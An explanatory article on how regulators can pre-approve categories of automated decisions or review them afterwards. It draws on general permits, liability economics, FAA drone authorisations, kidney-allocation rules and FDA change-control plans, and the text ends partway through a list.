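# Batch pre-approval and after-the-fact review of automated decisions in time-critical settings

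## What it means to approve automated decisions in batches

Batch pre-approval is a form of regulation in which a public authority approves a defined category of decisions in advance, so that an automated system can make them without individual approval. It is meant for systems that work too fast, or too often, for a person to check each decision before it takes effect. In after-the-fact review, someone examines decisions once they have taken effect. An authority can use either method or both.

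An output is a single decision or action of an automated system, such as one prescription renewal or one trade. If a system produces 20,000 outputs a day and a careful reviewer needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours a day, which would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, seven days a week. An organisation with enough money could hire them, but some outputs lose their value within seconds, such as a trade at a quoted price or a decision to block a card payment while the customer stands at the till. Three minutes of review is too slow for those outputs, however many reviewers are on duty.

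A system can make many decisions without having to make them quickly. If a system drafts 20,000 letters a day about pension entitlements, for example, the pensions agency could hold them for a week while staff check some of them. Batch pre-approval is hardest to avoid when a system must make many decisions quickly.

### The parties

In automated prescription renewal, which Utah has let an AI system try, the developer builds the system and the operator runs it. The operator may be a different organisation, such as a chain of clinics that licenses the software. The regulator decides what the operator may do with the system. The affected person is the patient, who may not know that software made the decision. An auditor, from either the regulator or an independent firm, examines the system or its outputs and reports on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported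 that the White House's SI Force had given developers of the most advanced AI models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Most of what the regulator knows comes from the companies it regulates. A declaration is anything an applicant or operator tells the regulator about the system, its outputs or its incidents. If it is false, incomplete or misleading, whether through deceit or carelessness, it is a misdeclaration. Some regimes rely heavily on declarations. *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021) points out that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, sets vehicle standards but leaves manufacturers to certify that they have met them.

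### One output, four procedures

Imagine a patient who asks at nine in the evening for a renewal of a blood-pressure drug.

Under case-by-case approval, a person or authority approves each output before it takes effect. For example, a system for renewing prescriptions reads the patient's record, drafts the renewal and places it in a queue. The next morning, a doctor reviews the draft for three minutes and signs it. If a recent blood test shows that the old dose is now unsafe, the doctor has a chance to notice before the patient takes another tablet. At three minutes each, one reviewer can get through 160 drafts in an eight-hour shift, but may give the last drafts less attention than the first.

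Under batch pre-approval, the regulator defines an approved category months before the request arrives. The category is the set of outputs that the approval covers, with its conditions and exclusions. It might cover renewals for adults who want the same dose of a drug on a fixed list and have had a blood test within the year. The system checks that the request meets those conditions, and the renewal takes effect at nine in the evening. A request that does not fit goes to a person. The saving in labour is large even if the preparation is slow, because 10,000 hours spent defining and testing this category would equal the labour used in ten days of case-by-case approval.

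After-the-fact review is any examination of an output once it has taken effect. It could begin when the patient complains or a hospital doctor wonders why nobody stopped the drug. The reviewer asks whether the renewal should have gone ahead, but does not give permission for it. It had already gone ahead, either because it fell within an approved category or because no rule required approval.

A delayed audit is a planned review of all outputs, or a sample of them, at a set interval after execution. If auditors examine 2% of each day's renewals after 30 days, they read 400 a day, which takes 20 reviewer-hours instead of the 1,000 needed to read them all. The renewal from nine in the evening has a one-in-fifty chance of being in the sample. By the time an auditor reads it, the patient may have finished the tablets, and the system has issued another 600,000 renewals. An audit on this timetable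 is therefore more useful for correcting later outputs than for correcting the ones it examines. The evidence age is the time between the outputs that auditors have examined and the outputs that the regulator now authorises based on that audit, which here is 30 days.

Lawyers and risk analysts have older terms for the same division, calling controls that apply before an event *ex ante* and those that apply afterwards *ex post*. According to Cooper and colleagues, people who work on AI safety and fairness sometimes say "assessment" and "audit" instead. Their two American examples are near opposite extremes. The Food and Drug Administration typically requires several phases of clinical trials before a new drug can be sold, a deliberately slow process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has little power to keep a new type of car off the road, and its strongest power is to recall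 faulty cars already sold. The timing of the control also determines who has to collect the evidence. A drug company must submit its trial data to get approval, whereas an agency that acts after the event usually has to find out for itself what went wrong.

### Two kinds of time pressure

Cooper and colleagues argue, in terms of decision theory, that waiting to act is itself an action and can do more damage than acting sooner on imperfect information. Such damage arises in two quite different situations, and a rule written for one may fit the other badly.

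In the case of routine speed, as with card payments and trades, every output is urgent. The urgency is predictable, and the system does much the same thing thousands of times, so the regulator can study a long run of past outputs before making a decision about the category. It can take as long as it likes to do this, even though nobody has time to consider each output individually.

An emergency arises when a decision that would normally go through a slow procedure cannot wait. Courts often face this problem. Because a full trial can take years, American judges may grant a preliminary injunction, an order that temporarily holds matters in place. To do so, they must predict whether waiting for the final judgment would cause irreparable injury. Public health offers a harsher example, though it didn't involve automation. During the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, authorities at the centres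 of the disease strictly quarantined people on even a remote suspicion of contact. Cooper and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that quarantining 66% fewer people could have achieved the same public health result, but nobody could have known that figure at the time.

Emergencies are rare and tend not to resemble one another, so a category written in advance may not cover the next one. The usual solution is retrospective authorisation, in which whoever acts seeks permission after the action has begun and faces set consequences if the authority refuses. This is much harder to justify when urgent decisions are routine, because an operator that knows its system will make 20,000 of them tomorrow can seek approval today.

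### What the regulator approves: a model, a category or an output

Medicine already uses approvals that differ in scope. The Food and Drug Administration approves a whole product when it approves a drug, while a doctor who signs a prescription approves a single output. Batch pre-approval falls between the two because it covers a category of action, such as "renewals of listed drugs at an unchanged dose".

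Most of the American debate in 2026 about approving AI has concerned whole models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models, the most capable ones, for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, as two members of Congress explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) described the outcome as de facto licensing. The administration had not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

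Three bills in Congress would put the review of models on a statutory footing. Hashim and colleagues compared them in early December, when none had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a regime for evaluating advanced models, and each would give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ over who does the testing and whether a developer needs a yes before release:

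| Bill | Before a model's release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer must obtain approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Model must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards; government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations |

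The MONITOR Act is the closest to a licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act goes further on testing, since its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Its sponsors also want "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

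All of this leaves open what an operator may do with a model once it is on the market, as the definitions show. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, defined a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because this test measures only the computing used to make a model, a model above the line might just draft marketing copy, while a much smaller one below it renews 20,000 prescriptions a day. Evaluators can look for dangers that a model carries into every use, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a blood test from eleven months ago is recent enough for a renewal.

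That second kind of question often falls to a specialist regulator or a state, so it matters whether federal law leaves the states room to answer it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills would displace stronger state laws. Celeste Maloy of Utah, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, presented the room it leaves for her state as one of its merits.

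The levels can also be combined. A federal body might clear a model for release, a state might approve a category of renewals for an operator to carry out with the model, and a doctor might still sign the renewals outside that category.

### The general permit

Approving a class of conduct in advance is an old technique in American administrative law. Agencies issue millions of permits, as Legal Planet's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014) notes. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise forbid, given at the agency's discretion and subject to court review. It places permits on a spectrum from specific to general. For a specific permit, an applicant describes a project, the agency investigates, and the permit it issues covers that project alone. An agency issues a general permit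 without considering a particular applicant. The permit defines a broad category of activity, and anyone whose activity fits may go ahead with little or no paperwork. An activity is "prohibited until permitted" under a specific-permit system and "permitted until prohibited" under a general permit.

Nationwide Permit 13 defines one such category. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses it to authorise bulkheads, which are walls that hold a shoreline in place. *General Permits*, a critical reply to Biber and Ruhl, discusses a version that for the most part covered only bulkheads less than 500 feet long that did not disturb wetlands or marsh. A landowner can check the length with a tape measure. The Corps does not have to evaluate each wall, because it evaluated walls of this kind when it wrote the permit.

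An agency therefore does most of the work on a general permit before issuing it. It usually has to make findings about the harm the whole category could cause, invite public comment and be ready to defend the result in court, which leaves little to do for each project. With specific permits, nearly all of this work waits until an application arrives. The public's chance to object also comes earlier with a general permit. Biber and Ruhl note that outsiders may in theory ask for closer scrutiny of a project under some general permits, but they would have to sift through the filings to learn that the project existed. A patient whose renewal goes through under an approved category is in much the same position, and the time to argue about the blood-test rule is when the regulator writes it.

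Unlike an exemption, a general permit lets the agency attach conditions, demand information and pull a particular project back for individual scrutiny. Under some permits, the applicant files a notice of intent describing its plans and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. Where a permit requires no notice, the agency may not know who is relying on it, which weakens enforcement. Automated systems have an advantage here because software can easily record every output, provided that the approval requires the operator to keep the records and hand them over.

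Biber and Ruhl would reserve general permits for activities that pass two tests taken from the federal law on filling wetlands. The risk of harm must be low, both for each instance and for all instances combined, and the instances must vary little. They recommend specific permits where risk and variation are both high, and something in between for mixed cases. Among practitioners, Benn and Fewell (2016), in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, welcomed the shift towards general permits under the Clean Water Act but kept a role for individual ones. Conservation groups were less content with how the Corps used its powers, and three were challenging Nationwide Permit 13 in court at the time of the critical reply.

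Of the requirements for batch approval, automation makes it hardest to keep total harm low across all instances. A landowner builds a bulkhead once, and the next landowner along the shore makes different mistakes, but an automated system acts under its permission 20,000 times a day and is liable to repeat the same mistake whenever the same circumstances recur. If one renewal in 10,000 seriously harms a patient, a reviewer who looks at renewals one at a time will judge each one very safe, even though together they seriously harm two patients a day, or 730 a year.

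## Choosing between advance approval, later review and both

Prescription renewals, card payments and share trades differ in ways that affect how a regulator should control them. Six tests cover most of the difference:

| Test | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Time available | Nobody can approve an output individually if it loses its value within seconds |
| Severity and reversibility of harm | Grave or permanent harm calls for control before the output takes effect |
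| Volume | A large number of outputs spreads the cost of preparing an approved category |
| Similarity of cases | One rule suits cases that are alike, while varied cases need individual judgement |
| Whether errors come to light | Later review cannot correct or deter errors that nobody notices |
| Operator's ability to pay | The threat of damages weakens once the possible harm exceeds the operator's assets |

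The tests can conflict. Automated trades happen too fast for anyone to approve each one, yet a run of bad trades can lose more money than the firm has. Review would come too late, and the firm might be unable to pay people who sued it, so the regulator has to rely on conditions set in advance.

### Comparing costs

Several of the tests fit into a single comparison if the regulator is willing to put them in money. Case-by-case approval is worth its cost when

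e × r × H > w + k

where e is the share of outputs that contain an error, r is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and H is the harm from one error. Multiplied together, they give the harm that reviewing one output prevents on average. On the other side, w is the cost of making someone wait and k is the cost of the review.

Suppose that the renewal system makes an error in 1% of cases and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Each review takes three minutes of a doctor's time, which costs $10 at $200 an hour, and waiting overnight costs the average patient $30 in missed doses and repeat calls, so w + k is $40. Review is then worth its cost if an error does more than about $6,700 of harm. Batch pre-approval is cheaper if an error does $5,000 of harm, because review prevents an average of only $30 of harm per renewal, but that figure rises to $300 if an error does $50,000 of harm.

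Volume matters because preparing an approved category costs money, although it cancels out of the formula by multiplying both sides equally. At $200 an hour, 10,000 hours of preparation cost $2 million. In the $5,000 case, batch pre-approval saves a net $10 per renewal, so an operator with 20,000 renewals a day recovers the $2 million in ten days. A small chain of clinics with 200 renewals a day would need 1,000 days, by which time the medical guidance might have changed.

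The formula also doesn't account for variation between cases, because e is an average. If 5% of requests come from patients with kidney disease and the system gets 10% of those wrong, its error rate for everyone else is about 0.5%. Even at $5,000 per error, reviewing a kidney patient's renewal prevents $300 of harm, while reviewing anyone else's prevents about $16. The regulator should leave kidney patients out of the approved category and let the other 19,000 renewals a day go ahead, though it would have included everyone based on the average alone.

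The regulator also has options other than three minutes of review or none. Cooper and colleagues stress that the trade-off between speed and accuracy is adjustable, and that the right setting depends on a system's purpose and surroundings. Their simplest example is image compression, which saves space by discarding detail that the eye would hardly notice. American courts make similar adjustments. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of undue delay substantially outweighs its value as proof.

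For renewals, a doctor could glance at each draft for 30 seconds while the patient waits online. If the glance catches only 20% of errors, it prevents $10 of harm in the $5,000 case, costs $1.67 in labour and barely delays the patient. This quick check is therefore worthwhile, even though the careful one is not. It would still take 167 reviewer-hours a day.

The comparison changes again if later review can undo some of the harm. Suppose an error does $50,000 of harm, but later review finds every error and reverses 90% of the damage. Advance review can then prevent only the remaining $5,000, which makes it worth $30 per renewal, and batch pre-approval becomes the cheaper choice before counting the cost of later review. If later review finds only half the errors, the average remaining harm is $27,500, and the value of advance review rises to $165 per renewal. The case for batch pre-approval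 with later correction therefore depends heavily on how many errors the later review finds.

### Where the formula fails

**Irreversible harm.** A 1% chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million both have an expected cost of $50, so the formula gives them equal weight. But an operator can budget for a steady stream of small losses and may not survive the large one. For death and permanent injury, no payment fully compensates the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* uses an economic model to show that relying on negligence claims alone is inefficient in such cases, and that the best policy may combine safety standards with liability. It is safer for a regulator to set a limit on irreversible harm than to count it as one more expected cost. For example, the regulator could exclude any output that might kill someone by itself, even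 if its expected cost is low.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Cooper and colleagues describe a dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the World Health Organization wanted a guarantee that antibodies conferred immunity before anyone certified them for treatment. Several medical professionals objected that waiting for all the evidence would also harm people's health. The precautionary principle, which requires those who create a risk to show that it is not significant, does not settle such a dispute, because both choices carry serious risk. A patient who runs out of a heart drug while a draft prescription waits for approval may suffer as much as one who receives the wrong dose.

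A single fault can make every decision in a batch wrong. An error rate of 1% could mean 200 faulty renewals every day, or 99 faultless days followed by one on which a corrupted drug list makes all 20,000 renewals wrong. The average is the same, but at $5,000 per error, the losses are $1 million a day in the first case and $100 million in a single day in the second, which could bankrupt an operator before anyone there knew what had happened.

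When many decisions share an error, as with the corrupted list, a reviewer who notices it can have the system stopped, which protects every later patient. If five reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of noticing, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Checking a handful of renewals early in the day would therefore give much of the protection with very little reviewing. But reviewers who consult the same corrupted list will all miss the error, and r falls to zero however many of them there are, so at least one check has to use information from another source.

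Reviewers may start to approve mechanically when errors are rare. A doctor who reads 160 drafts a day with an error rate of 1% will see one or two faulty ones, and clicking "approve" every time would be right 99% of the time. If r drops from 0.6 to 0.05, reviewing a renewal in the $50,000 case prevents only $25 of harm, which is less than the $40 the review costs. The change would be hard to notice from approval rates, which would rise only from 99.4% to 99.95%. To measure r, someone has to slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

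Reviewers can also reject good outputs, and the formula doesn't include the cost of those mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 2% of sound renewals and each refusal costs a patient $500, that adds nearly $10 to the average cost of a review. A reviewer who rejects anything unusual will have a better r but will also refuse more sound renewals, so a regulator should ask for both r and the rate of wrongful refusals.

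### When the threat of damages is enough

Some activities need no approval in advance because the people who carry them out expect to pay for any harm. In a negligence claim, a court reviews after the fact whether someone took enough care and, if not, orders them to pay damages. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that determine whether society should rely on liability or regulate an activity directly.

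Shavell used four factors to compare liability with regulation. The first is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves precautions to the party carrying out the activity, which works well if that party understands the risks better than a regulator does. The other factors are whether that party could pay in full for the harm it might cause, the chance that nobody would sue, and the administrative cost of each method. Shavell concluded that existing practice is broadly sensible, in that society leaves typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates many activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

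A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), states the argument mathematically. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h, the sum of spending on care and expected harm. But the party has assets of only y, and its victims sue with probability q, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y) instead.

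Suppose an error could cause $5 million of harm, the operator has $1 million, and half of victims sue. The operator would then pay $500,000 on average per accident, so it will take precautions suited to a harm one-tenth the actual size.

A regulator avoids this problem by requiring a set level of care before the activity begins. But because it cannot observe each party's h, it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for low-risk parties and too lax for high-risk ones. In Shavell's model, regulation is the better single method when suits are unlikely enough, the parties' assets are small enough or their risks are similar enough. Otherwise, liability is better. An extension of the model covers a risk that the regulator understands better than the parties do. For example, a regulator that receives incident reports from ten operators might know of a rare fault that each of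 them underestimates.

Harm from automated decisions is often unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The patient with the faulty renewal, for example, may blame a dizzy spell on age. Cooper and colleagues are doubtful about leaving it to individual victims to sue even when the accident is obvious, as in a driverless car crash. They think civil litigation would be infeasible if manufacturers could obscure responsibility, because each victim would have to prove it against a much richer opponent. On Shavell's reasoning, a low chance of a lawsuit is an argument for requirements that apply in advance.

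### Using a standard and liability together

Shavell's model usually favours using both methods. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and liability gives high-risk parties a reason to exceed it. Because of this added incentive, the standard should be lower than it would be under regulation alone. Liability adds nothing to the standard if suits are very unlikely or injurers have very few assets, and the standard is unnecessary if every victim sues and every injurer can pay.

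Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Even a rich company that every victim would sue may take the wrong amount of care, because it cannot be sure how much care a court will demand. An earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains the mechanism in detail. Extra care reduces the company's expected accident costs and also improves its chances in court.

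A company tends to take too much care when the legal standard is well known, because a little extra care makes it almost certain to win in court. It takes too little care when the standard is very uncertain, because the same extra care barely improves its chances and it expects to escape liability for some accidents anyway. It may also take too little care if additional precautions are expensive or if it underestimates what courts will require.

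A minimum safety standard makes the company take more care, which helps if it would otherwise take too little and makes matters worse if it would already take too much. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of settled law. A new kind of automated decision is probably closer to genetic engineering, at least until courts have decided some cases. That would support combining advance requirements with liability.

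Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, pointed out an error in the proof. The company's expected bill should depend on the average damage in cases it loses, but the article used the average across all accidents. They showed that the analysis holds if damages equal the harm expected in advance and if the probability of an accident does not depend on the factors that influence the court. They called these additional assumptions mild, but the first is restrictive because courts normally award compensation for the harm that occurred.

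In both models, the best minimum is lower than the level of care society would ideally want from the average party or from the company in question. This result applies to batch pre-approval only if operators remain liable for harm they cause while following the rules. If approval protects an operator from claims, it has no incentive to do more than the minimum, so the regulator must set a higher one.

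### Separating the rule from the check

A regulator can set a rule before a system goes into use and wait until later to check whether the operator obeyed it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) treats when a rule applies and when compliance is checked as separate choices. A rule can apply before a developer trains a model, after training but before use, or once the model is in use. The regulator can check compliance at the same stage or any later one, which gives six possible combinations. For instance, a regulator might forbid a lender to use race as an input and check compliance only if lending later differed sharply between racial groups.

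At the middle stage, automation gives the regulator a complete lending policy to inspect, because a trained model can be run on test cases before it affects anyone. This is new, since a bank manager who decides on loans by judgement usually cannot write down a complete policy. A rule about the model also holds the lender responsible for what it controls, without punishing it for a downturn in the economy.

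Gillis and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with a lender that can use a risky model, which lends freely, or a conservative one. The regulator scores the risky model at 5 in good times and −1 in bad times, and the conservative model at 2 in both. The lender always earns more from the risky model, with profits of 6 in good times and 2 in bad times, compared with 4 and 1 from the conservative one. A quarter of the time, the training data show that bad times are certain. Otherwise, the chance of good times is two in three. The regulator wants the lender to use the conservative model only when the data show that bad times are certain, but the lender prefers the risky model even then.

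| Regime | Regulator's average score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Severe penalty after any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before the model goes into use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Here c is the cost of an in-depth audit. The ban and the severe penalty both stop the lender from taking risks that the regulator would have welcomed. An audit can distinguish a lender that ignored the warning from one that was unlucky. Auditing only after a bad outcome is cheaper than auditing before use, because a law-abiding lender has a bad outcome only a quarter of the time. If c is 1, auditing before use gives the regulator a score of 1.75, which is worse than having no rule, while auditing after bad outcomes gives 2.5.

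These results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. The severe penalty reduces the lender's profit to −6. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a milder penalty, which reduced the profit to zero, would deter the lender only when the data gave the warning. By their figures, the milder penalty would bring the regulator 2.75 without any audit. They add that it could fail if good times sometimes followed a warning, since the lender might then gamble on them. Audits have a clearer advantage when luck plays a large part in outcomes and the law limits how much a lender can lose.

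Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains more generally why checking only after harm occurs saves money. For example, a $2,000 sprinkler system might reduce a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers would cost $500 per restaurant. If a court checks only after a fire, restaurants still install sprinklers, because going without means a 4% chance of paying $100,000. The risk of fire is then 1%, so the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

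Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it. With a $100,000 fine, an inspector has to visit at least 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, and these inspections cost $10 per restaurant. A restaurant is equally likely to be inspected whether or not it complies. Under the negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers is four times as likely to be checked as one with them, and restaurants that comply seldom need checking.

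The saving depends on conditions that automated systems may not meet. Shavell notes that the threat weakens when injurers cannot pay or victims struggle to prove what caused the harm, and that an accident may destroy the evidence, as when a fire burns the sprinklers. A faulty renewal destroys no evidence, and a regulator that requires logs of outputs can also make the operator keep the model and its test results. Gillis and colleagues add that delay is a problem if harm is continuing or widespread and someone needs to intervene at once. They also assume that the regulator can commit to auditing after every bad outcome, even though the lender in their example has always obeyed the rule. A regulator with a tight budget might be tempted to stop auditing, and the lender would then have no reason to obey.

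Gillis and colleagues would rely on outcomes alone if the cases a model handles in use are similar to those in its training and penalties are effective. If conditions are likely to change, they recommend rules about the model itself, with checks before use where the regulator has little power to punish later. These checks must cover the point on which the regulator and operator disagree, but they need not cover every detail of a complex model. In the lending example, a summary is useless if it doesn't distinguish the risky model from the conservative one, even if it describes everything else well.

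For blood-pressure renewals, this reasoning supports testing the system on difficult patient records before approval and investigating fully only if hospital admissions rise among its patients. That investigation depends on hospitals recording which patients had an automated renewal.

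## Defining the category of action to be approved

An approved category has to be definite enough for software to tell, without asking anyone, whether a request falls inside it. If two careful doctors could disagree about what counts as "the same dose", the programmer who writes the check will settle the matter, and the regulator may never find out how. A complete definition has eight parts:

| Part | Example for blood-pressure renewals |
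|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew a prescription at the same total daily dose for up to 90 days |
| Eligible cases | Adults who have taken a listed drug for at least six months |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, kidney disease, a hospital stay in the past 30 days |
| Required inputs | A blood test from the past year and a current list of medicines |
| System version | Version 4.2 of the software, with the March drug list |
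| Place | The operator's clinics in one state |
| Duration | Twelve months from the date of approval |
| Cases that fit no rule | A doctor decides, and nothing takes effect until then |

A list of eligible drugs, such as Utah's, covers only part of the second row. European competition law defines categories more fully in its block exemptions, which permit whole classes of business agreements at once.

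The definition should specify required inputs as carefully as exclusions. A blank field for kidney disease may mean that the patient doesn't have it or that nobody has checked. If the software treats a blank as "no", a patient whose records went missing will qualify more easily than one whose records are complete. The definition should therefore require the software to find a test result and to pass the request to a doctor if there isn't one.

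### Altitude ceilings for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a category of drone flights that is simple enough to draw on a map. Anyone who wants to fly a small drone in controlled airspace near an airport needs the FAA's authorisation first. In 2017, getting authorisation took so long that many such flights were impractical, according to *FAA begins drone map release*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots can now get an answer in near-real time at 726 airports through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), according to the FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)*.

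According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*, controllers and managers at each airport review approach and departure procedures, helicopter traffic and other factors in advance to decide where small drones could fly safely. They then set an altitude ceiling for each square of a grid around the airport. The agency may authorise a flight at or below that ceiling without further safety analysis.

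Suppose a map square has a ceiling of 200 feet. A pilot who wants to fly at 150 feet enters the plan in an app from an FAA-approved company. The software checks it against the map and current data, including temporary flight restrictions, and authorises the flight automatically if nothing conflicts. A request for 250 feet is outside the category. The FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability* (LAANC), an order to air traffic staff, requires the local air traffic manager to approve or deny it. Only pilots flying under Part 107, the FAA's main small-drone rule, can make such a request in LAANC, not recreational flyers.

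If the manager doesn't respond, the request expires three hours before the planned start, which amounts to a refusal. Under some general permits, a request is approved if the regulator doesn't respond. A regulator has to choose between these defaults for every request that the category doesn't cover. The FAA's default is safer when a wrong approval could put a drone in the path of a helicopter and a wrong refusal would make someone lose an afternoon of filming.

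Pilots must still apply for authorisation, as the FAA's *UAS Facility Maps* stresses, even if their flight is well below the map's ceiling. The application step gives the tower a record of each authorisation and lets it rescind any one of them, which it couldn't do if the FAA had declared all flights below 200 feet legal.

LAANC's approval category works well because location and altitude are easy to measure and account for much of the danger to other aircraft. The authorisation covers only airspace, and pilots remain responsible for checking the weather.

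### Rules for donor kidneys

Most medical decisions have no single measurement as useful as altitude. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) derives a category from past decisions about kidneys from deceased donors.

In the United States, an organ procurement organisation offers each kidney to a ranked list of compatible patients. The kidney deteriorates as refusals accumulate, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. The organisation can depart from the list's order and offer a kidney to someone further down, passing over patients with higher priority. Pollack and colleagues designed a system that recommends whether to depart from the order, but does not choose who should receive the kidney if the organisation does so.

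The models first estimate the probability, p, that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney. The researchers chose 100 because about 90% of the kidneys that were eventually accepted had been accepted by then. Kidneys still unplaced after that had a 58% chance of being discarded, compared with 20% at the start.

The next step is to decide how low p must be before a kidney should leave the list. Staying on the list when nobody will accept early has a cost of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Leaving it unnecessarily has a cost of β, because patients lose their turn. The expected costs are therefore 1 − p for staying and βp for leaving, and staying is the better choice when

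p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

Pollack and colleagues mainly used a β of 0.5, weighting an unnecessary departure half as heavily as a risk of waste, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. If β were 1, the threshold would fall to one-half and fewer kidneys would leave the list. Medical data cannot determine β, because β expresses how much fairness to waiting patients is worth. A regulator that approved such a system should set β itself rather than leave it to the developer.

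Two models then supply rules that a person can read. One is a decision tree, which sorts every kidney into exactly one group. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest (a collection of many decision trees), and a kidney may match several of these rules or none. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that found an early taker. A model certifies an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. For one group of kidneys, the tree's interval was 92% to 94%, so the tree certified staying on the list. For another, the interval was 49% to 71%, so the tree abstained.

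A kidney has dual certification if both models certify the same action. It has single certification if one model certifies an action and the other abstains. If both abstain or they certify opposite actions, the system defers the kidney for individual review. A kidney that matches none of the forest's rules gets an interval from 0% to 100%, which always makes that model abstain. The researchers tried the system on 21,574 kidneys that they had kept out of training:

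| Certification | Kidneys | Share of all kidneys | Share the audit would send for more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 17,121 | 79.4% | 10.0% |
| Single | 3,060 | 14.2% | 32.4% |
| None | 1,393 | 6.5% | Already deferred |

The last column comes from an audit of the rules. Pollack and colleagues propose that clinicians read the 113 rules behind the certified decisions instead of reviewing 21,574 organs. Reviewing the organs at three minutes each would take about 1,080 hours. Reading the rules would take about 900 hours even if clinicians spent a full working day on each, and the rules they approved would also apply to later kidneys.

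The audit was a hypothetical proof of concept, carried out by an AI agent based on GPT-6 with no clinician involved. The agent retained 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and flagged eight for reversal. Under those recommendations, 81% of the test kidneys would have remained eligible for automation. The agent chose its own 20 documents and wrote its own criteria, and the researchers had encouraged it to be permissive about retaining and reversing rules. The result shows that auditing a category rule by rule is possible, but it is weak evidence that the 62 retained rules are sound.

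The difference between dual and single certification is more informative because the system's decisions matched past outcomes more often when both models certified them. They matched for 85% of kidneys with dual certification, 57% of those certified only by the tree, and 61% of those certified only by the forest's rules. A cautious regulator could pre-approve decisions with dual certification and keep those with single certification under individual review.

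All eight rules flagged for reversal would take a kidney off the list, and the audit proposed keeping it on. Six of them concern acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function. One covers donors with a good overall risk score but a very high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys work badly. Few such kidneys were accepted early in the past, so the tree learned to remove them. Recent transplant studies suggest that this injury need not shorten how long a kidney lasts in the recipient. The model had correctly learned a past practice that may no longer be justified, and a reviewer could see this because creatinine appears explicitly in the rule.

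Reversing the rule might still be a mistake. If surgeons continue to refuse these kidneys, keeping them on the list will waste some of them, however good the research is. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge this for one of the eight rules, where early acceptance would depend on clinicians changing their behaviour.

### Approving future changes to a device

The drone ceilings and the kidney rules define what a system may do, but a regulator can also define in advance how a system may change. U.S. law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. Under § 360e–4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

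The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device describe the changes, the method for making them and their likely impact. The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance explains what belongs in each part:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically and whether they will apply to every device or vary by hospital.
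- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark before testing.
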